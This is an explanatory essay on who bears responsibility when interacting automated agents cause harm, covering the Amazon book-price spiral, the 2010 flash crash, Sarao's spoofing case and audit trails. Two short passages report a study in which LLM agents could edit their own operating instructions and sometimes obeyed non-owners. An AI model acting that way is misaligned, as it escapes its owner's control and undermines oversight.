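# Who is responsible when harm emerges from interacting agents that each followed their rules

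## How harm can arise when every program follows its rules

Automated systems with different owners constantly interact on stock exchanges, shopping sites, roads and power grids. Each can do what its builder intended and what its owner was entitled to ask of it, and together they can still produce a market crash, a blackout or an absurd price. The question of who is responsible for such harm is partly legal and partly philosophical, and people were asking it well before the current generation of AI. In this debate, an *agent* is any program that acts on its own within limits set by someone else, from a fixed trading formula to an AI model that plans and uses tools. *Emergent harm* is harm that several agents produce by interacting and that none of them would have produced alone.

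### The $23 million book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's lab looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but only two sellers offered new copies, and the lower price was $1,730,045.91.

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes the price changes seen by reloading the page over the following days. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The news agency UPI (2011) reported the same two multipliers.

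If bordeebook's price at the start of a round is *b*, profnath sets its price to 0.9983*b*, and bordeebook then moves to 1.270589 × 0.9983*b*, or about 1.268*b*. Every round adds nearly 27 percent, so the price doubles in just under three days. The prices Eisen recorded fit this closely. On the second day he watched, bordeebook's price reached $3,536,675.57. Eight more rounds at that rate would bring it to $23.7 million, and it peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93 plus $3.99 for shipping. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. The second price is still 1.27 times the first, which suggests that someone had reset profnath's price and left bordeebook's program running.

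Neither rule does anything alarming by itself. Against a rival with a fixed price of $50, profnath's formula settles at $49.92 and bordeebook's at $63.53. If both sellers used profnath's formula, their prices would drift slowly downwards. As Eisen noted, prices spiral upwards only when the two sellers react to each other and the product of their factors is greater than one. With bordeebook's markup unchanged, profnath would have had to undercut by more than 21 percent for prices to fall. An engineer who tested either program against stable prices would have found nothing wrong, except perhaps that it had no upper limit. Eisen also noted the missing limit, and a ceiling in either program would have stopped the loop.

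Some of this is inference, because Eisen never saw the code. Eisen could only guess why a seller would want to charge more than its rival, and suggested that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, with the markup covering the cost. Eisen doesn't mention anyone paying these prices, so there was probably no damage, but the case shows the mechanism unusually clearly.

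### Three meanings of "following the rules"

When someone says after an accident that every system followed the rules, they may mean that each program executed as written, that each owner obeyed the law, or that each agent followed the rules of the *venue* (the exchange, platform or protocol where the agents met).

A program often complies with its specification, the law or an exchange's rules while violating one of the others. A pricing program can work exactly as designed while carrying out an illegal price-fixing deal between its owners, and such cases have reached the courts. A program with a bug can misprice a book without breaking any law. An exchange can cancel trades that no statute forbids, and it can also tolerate conduct for which a court later punishes a trader.

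Each meaning of "following the rules" directs attention to a different party. If a program departed from its specification, suspicion falls on the *developer*, who built it. If the program worked but its use was unlawful, suspicion falls on the *deployer*, who put it to work. If everyone kept to the venue's rules and harm still followed, attention turns to the people who wrote those rules. In the book case, both programs seem to have executed correctly, and a seller may lawfully ask almost any price for a book. Neither Eisen nor UPI addressed whether Amazon's rules for sellers allowed such prices, although UPI did report Eisen's guess that an Amazon employee had noticed the prices and corrected them by hand. If that guess is right, Amazon was able to stop the loop but had no automatic way to do so.

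Even the plainest of the three meanings, "it did what the program says", is harder to apply to AI agents. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on large language models their own email accounts, file storage and chat channels, and had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. Each agent could edit the files that held its own operating instructions. When an agent can do that, the instructions in force on the day of an accident may not be the ones its owner wrote.

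### Many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave the general difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) restates the four levels at which Nissenbaum saw the problem. First, companies produce software with nobody in charge of every decision. Second, scattered groups of engineers write separate modules and borrow others from outside. Third, finished systems depend on other finished systems, which may be unreliable or fit together badly. Fourth, hardware adds its own faults, which are hard to tell from faults in the code.

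The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) discusses a standard example, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and any one of them might not have been fatal without the others.

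The book loop belongs to the level where finished systems depend on each other. The people behind the Therac-25 radiation machine were working, however loosely, on one product, but the two booksellers had no common employer, no contract with each other and perhaps no idea that the other was using a formula. AI agents can involve even more parties. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who configures it, from the provider of the underlying model and from non-owners, who only send it messages. In several of their cases, the agents did what non-owners asked.

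Thompson (2017) holds that people can still be responsible for a harm to which many contributed. *Designing Responsibility* points out that if the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" clears one person, it clears each of the others in turn, until nobody is responsible. Each bookseller could likewise say that their formula would have been harmless had the other seller's been different, but since this is equally true of both, it cannot excuse either.

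Thompson concedes that even after an inquiry has found every individual error, the errors can look small next to the disaster. He proposes naming in advance the people who must oversee the structure and repair it, so that they are clearly responsible if they later fail to do so. This is feasible inside a single organisation. In a marketplace of strangers, the venue is usually best placed to take on the job, since it can see both sides' prices.

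### The responsibility gap and its critics

A more radical worry is that nobody is responsible for what some machines do. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the premise that responsibility requires control, so it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she knew the relevant facts and was free to choose among alternatives. For ordinary machines, the operator is therefore responsible while the machine works as the manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not.

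Neither half of that division works for machines that keep learning after delivery. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own parameters since installation, and no operator had given a bad command. Matthias thinks nobody had enough control to deserve the blame, but allows in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be at fault for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers.

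The booksellers' programs were, as far as outsiders could tell, fixed formulas. Matthias holds that errors in conventional programs are always the programmer's, so the argument does not strictly apply to them, but they raise a milder form of the same difficulty. Each seller chose only one of the two factors and could not tell from its own formula alone whether prices would climb. Either seller could have stopped the climb by changing its factor or adding a ceiling, so the spiral was harder to foresee than to prevent. Matthias comes close to describing this case when observing that designers of learning machines hand part of their control to the operating environment. On a marketplace, that environment consists largely of other people's programs, which can make the results of even a fixed formula hard to predict.

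Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts replies into those that doubt such gaps exist, those that accept them without much concern, and those that think the concern is justified. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Deborah Johnson (2014), the best-known doubter, separates two decisions that Matthias runs together: releasing a machine that nobody can predict, and letting nobody answer for it. The first does not require the second, so on her account a gap would appear only if people chose to allow it. Engineers owe the public professional duties whether or not they can foresee everything their products do, and the law already holds people liable for some outcomes they could not control.

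Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), arguing that many people are responsible in cases where Matthias finds no one responsible. Anyone who caused a harm and had a prior obligation to guard against that kind of harm must answer for it, even if they took every proper care. Kiener's model is a lorry driver who runs over a child purely through bad luck. We would think badly of the driver if he said it had nothing to do with him. Kiener then describes a case much like emergent harm. Carol's software speeds a car up when its sensors detect a clear road, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for one. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused the crash, and neither person was at fault, but Kiener argues that both owe the victims an explanation.

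Both replies seem to rebut the claim that a gap is inevitable, but they settle less than a victim would want. Kiener's "answering" means explaining, acknowledging and perhaps apologising, all of which a person can do without paying compensation. It also depends on a prior obligation. Drivers clearly have one towards pedestrians, but people would dispute whether a bookseller is obliged to stop its pricing formula and a stranger's from driving each other's prices ever higher.

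Johnson's reply also needs an identifiable person in some role. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe a case with no such person, in which an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. They suggest borrowing from maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it when the owner is out of reach. A court might likewise seize the agent's operating funds, though this could compensate people only up to the amount of those funds.

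### The legal vocabulary

Suppose a university library had let a purchasing program order the book at its peak price and could not recover the money from the seller. What would the library have to show to recover it from anyone else?

It would begin with *causation in fact*, meaning that a defendant's conduct contributed to the loss. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened but for that conduct. Both sellers' formulas pass, because the price would have stayed ordinary if either one had been absent. Awkwardly, the library's own decision to buy by machine passes too. Passing the test makes someone one cause among several, as Thompson stresses, but not necessarily the important one.

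*Foreseeability* asks whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected this kind of harm. It does not require anyone to have foreseen the exact price of $23,698,655.93. Thompson applies the same idea to executives, who need not have predicted a particular subordinate's lapse if they should have known such lapses were probable. Eisen learned while watching the page that Amazon's retailers were increasingly using pricing programs, so a seller that tied its price to a rival's had some reason to suspect the rival was doing the same.

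*Negligence* is liability for harm that a person causes by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of it. The obvious candidate for that failure here is the missing price ceiling, since adding one would have taken a line or two of code. Under *strict liability*, the defendant is liable for harm that came from its activity, however careful it was. Legislatures and courts reserve strict liability for particular activities, such as blasting with explosives, and selling books is not one of them.

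*Product liability* is the liability of those who make or sell a defective product. It is often strict, although US courts that judge a design tend to weigh its risks against the cost of a safer alternative, which is close to asking whether the maker took reasonable care. Eisen mentions companies that supplied pricing software to retailers, and the library might argue that a pricing tool with no ceiling is defectively designed. The library's claim would probably fail anyway, because in most legal systems product liability covers injury and property damage but not purely financial loss.

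### Four kinds of inquiry

Finding out who was responsible is more than one task. Cooper and colleagues use the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability as a relation between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can question, judge and perhaps punish the actor. Who must answer, for what and to whom all depend on the forum, and there may be four forums after a serious failure.

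A safety investigator has to establish what happened and how to prevent it from happening again. International aviation rules make prevention the only purpose of an air-accident investigation and exclude blame from it. For the book, an investigator could report the two multipliers and the missing ceilings and recommend a site-wide limit, without discussing fault. Some broader inquiries also choose not to assign blame. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 wrote that its aim "has not been to assign individual blame". Thompson thinks this was a mistake, because an account that leaves out individual responsibility is a poor guide for the people who next hold the same posts. Thompson also cites a co-chairman's admission that a list of bad actors would have broken up the commission.

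A regulator checks whether a firm it supervises broke a rule, and it can often act before anyone has lost money. It can also change the rule, so it is the natural body to deal with conduct that was harmful but permitted.

Civil courts have a narrower job, which is to decide whether the defendants a claimant has sued must pay and how much. They usually decide based on what is more likely than not. They do not rule on the liability of a contributor nobody sued, and without a loss like the library's there is no claim for damages.

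A criminal court decides whether the defendant committed a defined offence. The prosecution has to prove this to a much higher standard, which in common-law countries is beyond reasonable doubt. Most serious offences require a guilty state of mind, which the court has to find in a person, not a pricing formula. A seller who forgot to set a price ceiling does not have that state of mind. Several of these bodies investigated the 2010 US flash crash, and they emphasised different people's roles in it.

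## The 2010 US flash crash: what investigators found and who was punished

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 percent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises share trading, investigated this "flash crash" together. Their staff's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), issued twelve days later, reported no evidence of hacking, terrorism or a mistyped order. It described many traders and trading programs reacting to each other, lawfully as far as anyone then knew. In 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed illegal orders on the day of the crash. Nearly everyone else involved seems to have kept the law, and Sarao, the one proven lawbreaker,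 may have made little difference.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

The trouble started in one product, the E-mini. This futures contract is worth $50 times the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, and trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago exchange operator CME Group. A fund manager who owns shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-minis, which earns money if the index drops.

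Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. Prices had been slipping all day, volatility was high, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a fund manager began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. The agencies did not name the firm, but within eight days the press had identified it as Waddell & Reed, a mutual-fund company in Overland Park, Kansas (InvestmentNews, *Waddell & Reed*, 2010). Its selling program aimed for 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", in the words of the final joint report that the agencies' staff completed in September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length.

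At first, traders bought the contracts the program was selling. Some were investors who wanted to keep them. Others were fast traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold much for long. Arbitrageurs, who buy something where it is cheap and simultaneously sell its equivalent where it is more expensive, also bought. They spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market by buying E-minis in Chicago and selling either the companies' shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index and trades like a share.

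Between 2:41 and 2:44 the E-mini fell by about 3 percent, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the final report. The steepest part of the fall came next, as fast traders began passing contracts quickly back and forth, which the staff compared to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 percent of the market's volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. By 2:45:28 the order book, the exchange's running list of unfilled orders, held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

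At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to interrupt chains of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level, and the safeguard pauses trading when such a chain would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points. Traders could still enter or withdraw orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to where it had been before the drop.

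For many individual shares and funds, the worst came after the halt. Market makers, firms that quote prices for both buying and selling, had in many cases withdrawn their real offers and left *stub quotes*, such as an offer to buy at one cent. A stub quote technically meets a market maker's duty to quote on both sides, but nobody intends to trade at it. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with these stub quotes. Bids for the consulting firm Accenture dropped from about $30 to one cent in seven seconds, before the share price recovered seconds later.

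### Why a volume target can speed up selling

Sellers who tie their sales to volume usually do so because heavy trading suggests many willing buyers, who can absorb a large order without much effect on the price. Heavy trading does not suggest this when it comes from traders passing the same contracts among themselves.

In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. Fast traders then start reselling to one another, and volume rises to 40,000 a minute, although no new investors have arrived who want to keep the contracts. The program's sales rise to 3,600 a minute. Its rule implies that the market can now absorb four times as much selling, but the market may be able to absorb less than before.

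The program's sales can lead it to sell even more if the contracts circulate often enough. If every contract it sells changes hands *n* times within the minute, then 100 contracts produce 100*n* of volume, and the program follows by selling another 9*n*. Each round of sales is therefore larger than the one before if *n* is above about 11, much as the two booksellers' prices climbed because the product of their factors was greater than one. Below that threshold, the rounds shrink. Real markets are more complicated, and how often the program's own contracts circulated cannot be determined from the hot-potato figures.

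The program did speed up on the day. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes or so before the halt, roughly 2,600 a minute, and the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at roughly 7,000 a minute. The fastest selling therefore came while the price was already rising, so the feedback can explain only part of the fall.

### How much the sell program explains

In their final report, the agencies' staff treated Waddell & Reed's program as the trigger for the crash in an already fragile market. They had good reason to single it out, since no other trader had changed its E-mini position by so much in a single day since the start of the year. For the preliminary findings, CFTC staff had examined the ten accounts with the largest net purchases and the ten with the largest net sales. The vast majority both bought and sold in the hour of the crash, but Waddell & Reed's only sold. The staff also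 noted, in the firm's favour, that it and others had carried out hedges of similar size before.

Waddell & Reed replied that the trades were part of the normal running of its funds and that it was a "bona fide hedger" (CNNMoney, 2010). It added that it believed more than 250 firms had been trading E-minis during the sell-off. CFTC and SEC staff also counted about 250 firms executing E-mini trades in that hour, on behalf of thousands of accounts, but the point is weak because the number of firms trading has no bearing on how much any one of them sold.

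CME Group (2010) made better arguments the day after the report came out. It said that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and that the firm had sold more than half of them while the market was rising. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the program accounted for less than 5 percent of sales. Other traders could not have known how large the whole order was. CME also insisted that the orders and the way the firm had entered them were legitimate and in line with market practice. CME had its own reputation to protect, since the staff had concluded that the crash was triggered in its market, but nobody seems to dispute the figures.

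The 5 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, the program set its sales by the previous minute's volume, so its share fell below 9 percent whenever trading picked up. In the invented example, it sells 900 contracts in a minute when 40,000 change hands, which is just over 2 percent. Second, total sales count a contract again each time it was resold in the hot-potato trading, which inflates the total against which CME measured the program.

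A fairer comparison leaves out the traders who were only passing contracts on. Kirilenko and colleagues separated the accounts that built up large one-way positions over the day, which they took to be mostly institutional investors. Between 2:32 and the halt, sellers in this group sold 33,944 more contracts than buyers in it bought. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in that time, roughly the size of the entire gap. This doesn't prove that there would have been no crash without the program, since other sellers might have behaved differently, but it makes the program hard to dismiss as one small order among many.

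Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, reached a similar view by simulation. Their model has two fast traders and a third participant representing all other traders. When the third participant was active half the time, 53 percent of the simulated markets crashed, and 68 percent did with extra selling pressure modelled on Waddell & Reed's. When it was active 80 percent of the time, none crashed without the extra selling and only 2 percent crashed with it. In this model, the withdrawal of other traders mattered more than the large order. The researchers acknowledge that other models could also produce crashes.

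There was even a dispute about how the program sold. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the program never submitted orders designed to execute immediately against existing bids. If so, it only waited for buyers and would be a much less likely trigger. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, used data from Waddell & Reed itself and found that about half of its sell orders were market orders, which execute immediately at the best available price.

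### The fast traders

Many people suspected fast traders of either causing the crash or leaving the market during it. Kirilenko and colleagues could check because the CFTC gave them access to confidential records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with an identifier for each account. From more than 15,000 accounts, they selected those that bought and sold throughout the day while holding little, and labelled the sixteen busiest "High Frequency Traders". They based this classification on the three days before the crash so that behaviour during the crash could not affect it.

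On those earlier days, the sixteen accounts did about 34 percent of all trading. They still did nearly 29 percent on 6 May, so they had not left the market. But they could never have supported the market against a program selling 75,000 contracts. They held no more than about 4,000 contracts between them on any of the four days, and no more than 6,000 together with the slower market makers. Shortly before the halt, the fast traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought a little earlier, and the price fell considerably further as they sold.

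The researchers then tested, second by second, how changes in the fast traders' holdings moved with the price. As prices fell on 6 May, this relationship was not measurably different from that of the previous three days, although it did change for the slower market makers. During the crash, the fast traders' programs therefore seem to have done roughly what they always did.

A fast trader can argue that its program worked as designed, that it broke no law, and that the E-mini market imposed no duty on anyone to keep buying. A critic can answer that the ordinary behaviour was the problem. Over the three normal days, the fast traders' accounts made 34 percent of the sales that executed immediately against waiting buyers, but 55 percent of such sales just before a price drop. They were usually among the first to sell. On those days, the price moved by only about two or three dollars per contract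 in the seconds after these accounts traded this way, whereas on 6 May their selling added to a fall that was already under way. The study does not settle this disagreement, because the researchers explicitly draw no causal inference from the way holdings and prices moved together.

The paper's agreement with the official account should also not count as independent confirmation, because all four researchers worked for the CFTC at some point as employees or contractors, and the final staff report drew in part on an early version of the paper. The records were also limited to completed trades, so a trader who placed huge orders and cancelled nearly all of them would hardly appear. Nobody could have appreciated this limitation in 2010.

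### Links between the markets

Menkveld and Yueshen examined the link between the futures and stock markets. Arbitrageurs normally keep the prices of the E-mini and SPY in step, so a large seller in Chicago can in effect reach buyers in the far bigger stock market. According to their estimate, as Aldrich and colleagues report it, this link broke at about 2:44:27, a minute before the bottom, and did not recover until about 2:53:33. Waddell & Reed's program would then have been selling only to the buyers left in the futures market. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. They add that such a breakdown can be extremely costly for the large seller, so Waddell & Reed, the firm most people blamed, may also have been one of the bigger losers.

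Aldrich and colleagues found that signals kept passing between the markets after arbitrage had stopped. Until the halt, orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange kept adjusting about seven or eight milliseconds after each price change in Chicago. The response disappeared after the halt and did not return until about 2:55. Arbitrageurs had bought futures and sold shares against them as prices fell, and the researchers suspect they stopped because they had reached their clearing firms' limits on such positions.

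The share exchanges' own rules complicated events further. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved too quickly, while other exchanges carried on. Two exchanges stopped sending orders to a third, NYSE Arca, under a rule that allowed this when another exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond. Each of these rules is reasonable enough for a single exchange. The agencies' staff considered whether together they had cut sellers off from buyers, but also recorded the view that the New York slowdown had given buyers time to arrive. Nearly 83 percent of the securities with the most extreme prices did not trade on the New York exchange, so its slowdown could not have affected them directly.

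Aldrich and colleagues also found a problem that the official investigators had missed. From 2:42:45, some off-exchange trades in SPY appeared late in the public price feed, mixed in with current ones, so the feed jumped between old and new prices for about three and a half minutes. The rules allowed a delay of up to 90 seconds, and the trades were labelled as out of sequence only once the delay reached that length. Fast traders who saw the jumping prices might sensibly have stopped trading until they knew which were current. The researchers could not tell whether the late reports drove traders away like this or were just a result of the frantic trading. They also doubt that the five-second halt in the futures market alone caused the recovery, because SPY continued to fall for about 15 seconds after that market reopened.

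CME Group has maintained that the problem lay entirely outside the futures market. Its analysis found that futures prices moved in a much narrower range than SPY's at the height of the crisis, which it took as proof of a deeper order book. CME Group (2015) went further and stated that it had concluded "along with regulators" that the futures market did not cause the crash. This is difficult to reconcile with a staff report that began its account with a futures order and found almost no buyers in the futures order book at 2:45:28.

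These explanations are more compatible than they first appear. A large order without a price limit, fast traders willing to hold only small positions, and a broken link to the stock market could all have contributed within the same few minutes. The main disagreement is over how much weight to give each, which depends on the test of causation discussed in a later section.

### "No one culprit"

When the final report came out, Bart Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, summed it up in his statement *Crash Cart*: "as many have guessed, there was no one culprit". He recommended automatic pauses and other ways to steady markets, and did not propose punishing anyone.

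Neither agency appears to have sanctioned Waddell & Reed or any fast trader over the crash, and it is not obvious what the charge would have been. The firm seems to have followed the rules in all three senses: the sell program ran as its users had set it, the law does not forbid selling a lot of futures quickly, and the venue had declared the orders legitimate. The best argument against the firm would have been carelessness, since a minimum price in the program would have stopped it from selling into a collapse, just as a price ceiling would have stopped the booksellers. But a fund that hedges because it fears a crash would not want a minimum price to switch off its hedge when the crash arrives.

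Secrecy rules also protected most of those involved. US law generally forbids the CFTC to publish information about individual traders, so its staff did not name the big seller. Kirilenko and colleagues reported only on groups of accounts, so their work does not identify the sixteen fast-trading firms. Waddell & Reed had to explain itself because journalists found out its name. Its shares fell 5 percent on the day of its statement.

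### What Navinder Sarao admitted

Sarao traded E-minis from his parents' house in suburban London. Police arrested him in April 2015 on US charges. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), he faced 22 criminal counts with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison.

Sarao was accused of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his main program placed four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices, starting at least three or four steps above the best price on offer. As the market moved, the program shifted all of them to keep that distance. Other traders could see the orders but were unlikely to trade against them.

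On 6 May 2010 Sarao ran this program for more than four hours and 25 minutes in total. It changed its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 lots traded. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million or slightly more, and made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the book. Sarao also placed other spoof orders. The program's orders disappeared at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, a minute or two before the steep fall started and about five minutes before the bottom. Unlike the booksellers' formulas, his program was built to mislead, so he was breaking the law by running it as designed.

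In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. That month, Judge Andrea Wood entered a consent order, a judgment that both sides have agreed to, in the CFTC's separate civil case. The order banned Sarao from trading for life and required him to give up $12.9 million in profits and pay a penalty of $25.7 million, twice the profits. The profits came from a scheme that had lasted for years, so neither sum measured other investors' losses in the crash.

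Sarao admitted less than his nickname, "the flash crash trader", suggests. He admitted that he had manipulated the price of the E-mini on at least twelve days, including 6 May, and that his actions had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders that day. For the remaining steps, the order cites the agencies' preliminary report, in which the imbalance contributed to a sudden loss of liquidity (the supply of willing traders), and that loss, "in conjunction with other market events", contributed to the crash. Sarao therefore admitted adding to one of several conditions behind the crash. In the CFTC's account of the order, he does not admit that he caused the crash or that it would not have happened without him.

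In the order, the violation for 6 May 2010 is price manipulation. The findings of spoofing as a separate offence begin on 16 July 2011, when a specific ban in the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis, came into force. His conduct on the day of the crash was still unlawful, because manipulation was already illegal.

To argue that Sarao's orders affected prices, the government relied on an analysis by the finance professor Terrence Hendershott, who concluded that an excess of sell orders tends to come before falling prices. Aldrich and colleagues tested this using the full order book, including orders that never traded, on 34 days in 2010 and 2011. They measured how the gap between sell and buy orders at each price level related to the price change over the next five seconds. Sarao's usual 2,400 contracts, placed at his usual distance, were associated with a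 fall of at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent), while the market had dropped by about 500 basis points. When the researchers left 6 May out of the sample, even that tiny effect was no longer statistically significant.

They had other reasons for doubt. The order book had been similarly lopsided on several days in late April and early May, and Sarao had also run his program in late April, without any crash. According to the government, he had manipulated the market on at least eleven other days, and nothing like the 6 May crash happened on any of them.

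I would not treat the case as closed, though.

An average taken mostly over ordinary days may be a poor guide to a day when buyers were disappearing. Aldrich and colleagues concede that nobody can now disprove that other firms' programs were watching for imbalances deep in the order book, or that ordinary traders left the market partly because of them. They argue more firmly that, even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen that spoofing would set off something so large.

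This could have affected Sarao's sentence, because US sentencing guidelines for fraud count only losses that were reasonably foreseeable, but in the end it made little difference. In January 2020 Judge Virginia Kendall sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in a London jail, plus a year of home confinement, according to his lawyers at Dechert (2020). The prosecutors had asked for leniency. According to The London Economic, they praised his cooperation and said greed had not motivated him, although he had made nearly a million dollars on the day of the crash. Both sides described him as autistic and said he had treated trading as a video game.

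His cooperation did lead to charges against others. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* describes how he taught investigators to recognise cheating in the order book, after which the government reprogrammed its detection software. Prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen people with spoofing, some of them from fast-trading firms. None of those charges were for the hot-potato trading of 6 May.

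### Cancelled trades and losses that stood

Investors got more immediate help from the exchanges than from any court. The exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities. The shares involved were worth about $212 million at 2:40 prices. More than two-thirds of the securities were, like SPY, exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of assets and trade as shares do.

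After the crash, the exchanges and FINRA decided to cancel only trades at least 60 percent away from the last price at or before 2:40. For everyday errors in one or a few securities, they typically use a threshold of 10 to 20 percent. Suppose an investor's stop-loss order sold 100 shares of a fund that was at $40 at 2:40. If the shares sold for $15.60 each, 61 percent down, the sale would be cancelled and the investor would get them back. If they sold for $16.40, 59 percent down, the sale would stand and the investor would be $2,360 worse off than at the 2:40 price.

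The cancellations helped short sellers as well as frightened savers. Short sales, in which a trader sells borrowed shares hoping to buy them back at a lower price, made up 74 percent of the cancelled trades at five cents or less. Cancelling could also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. Someone who had bought shares at one cent and already resold them at $30 would lose the purchase but still have to deliver the shares.

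There seems to be no official total for the losses that remained. The preliminary report allows a rough estimate for exchange-traded funds, because it sorts their trades between 2:40 and 3:00 by how far the price had fallen. About 21,700 trades, worth $219 million, were priced between 10 and 60 percent below the 2:40 level and so missed the threshold for cancellation. Depending on where in each band the prices lay, the sellers received between about $46 million and $84 million less than they would have at 2:40, and the buyers kept the difference.

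## Reconstructing which agent did what

To decide which trades to cancel after the flash crash, the exchanges needed only each trade's time and price and a reference price from 2:40. To explain why the trades had happened, investigators also had to know who had placed each order and what that trader's program was reacting to, and no single body had all of this information. An *audit trail* is a time-stamped record that links each action to the party behind it. Without one, investigators can hardly begin to ask who was at fault.

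The book loop was unusually easy to reconstruct because the two sellers' formulas were simpler than most programs. Each formula depended on one number, the rival's price, so Eisen was able to work out both from prices on a public web page.

### What the record has to contain

An investigator first needs the sequence of events, so the clocks behind different records have to agree. Each action must also be traceable to a person or company, not just to a login. The investigator then needs the information each agent had when it acted, which can differ from what was true at the time, as when late trade reports muddled the public price feed during the flash crash. The records should also show the order, message or payment the agent sent and the version of the rule or model that produced it, because the owner may have changed that rule or model afterwards.

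A record can contain all of this and still leave out what an investigator needs. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) distinguishes records that let an investigator replay a decision from records that let them judge it. Suppose a bank's fraud model gives a payment a score of 0.72, and the bank reviews only payments that score 0.75 or higher. The payment goes through and turns out to be fraudulent. With the inputs and the model version, an investigator can run the model again and get 0.72. To judge the decision, they also need to know why the bank chose 0.75 for this kind of payment, what other information was available, and whether staff could have intervened.

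Replay therefore shows that a program did what it was built to do, which is only the first of the three meanings of "following the rules". A log of the model's inputs and scores doesn't show whether the program's owner took reasonable care, because that depends on the threshold.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders for US shares and options, is probably the most ambitious record of this kind. It replaced a patchwork of older systems. For decades, brokers had answered regulators' questions on forms called "blue sheets", which became electronic in the late 1980s. Separate audit trails for Nasdaq shares and for options followed, after settlements with the SEC in 1996 and 2000.

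The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails and Data Sources* (2026) explains that the blue-sheet system, which still exists, covers only completed trades. A spoofer like Sarao, whose spoof orders hardly ever traded, would barely appear in it. Combining sources was slow and error-prone because an analyst could join two sets of records only if the records shared a field, such as an order number, and often they did not.

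The SEC proposed a single trail on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the crash. According to Thomases in *A Step in the Right Direction*, dozens of regulators then took four months to untangle the fast traders' activity. The law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule* attributes the new rule to the SEC's experience of the crash, but the proposal came so soon afterward that the agency had presumably started on it earlier. When it adopted the rule, the SEC wrote in *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) that regulators had to "cobble together disparate data" from incomplete and inaccurate systems. It approved the exchanges' detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported the system complete in July 2024, fourteen years after the crash.

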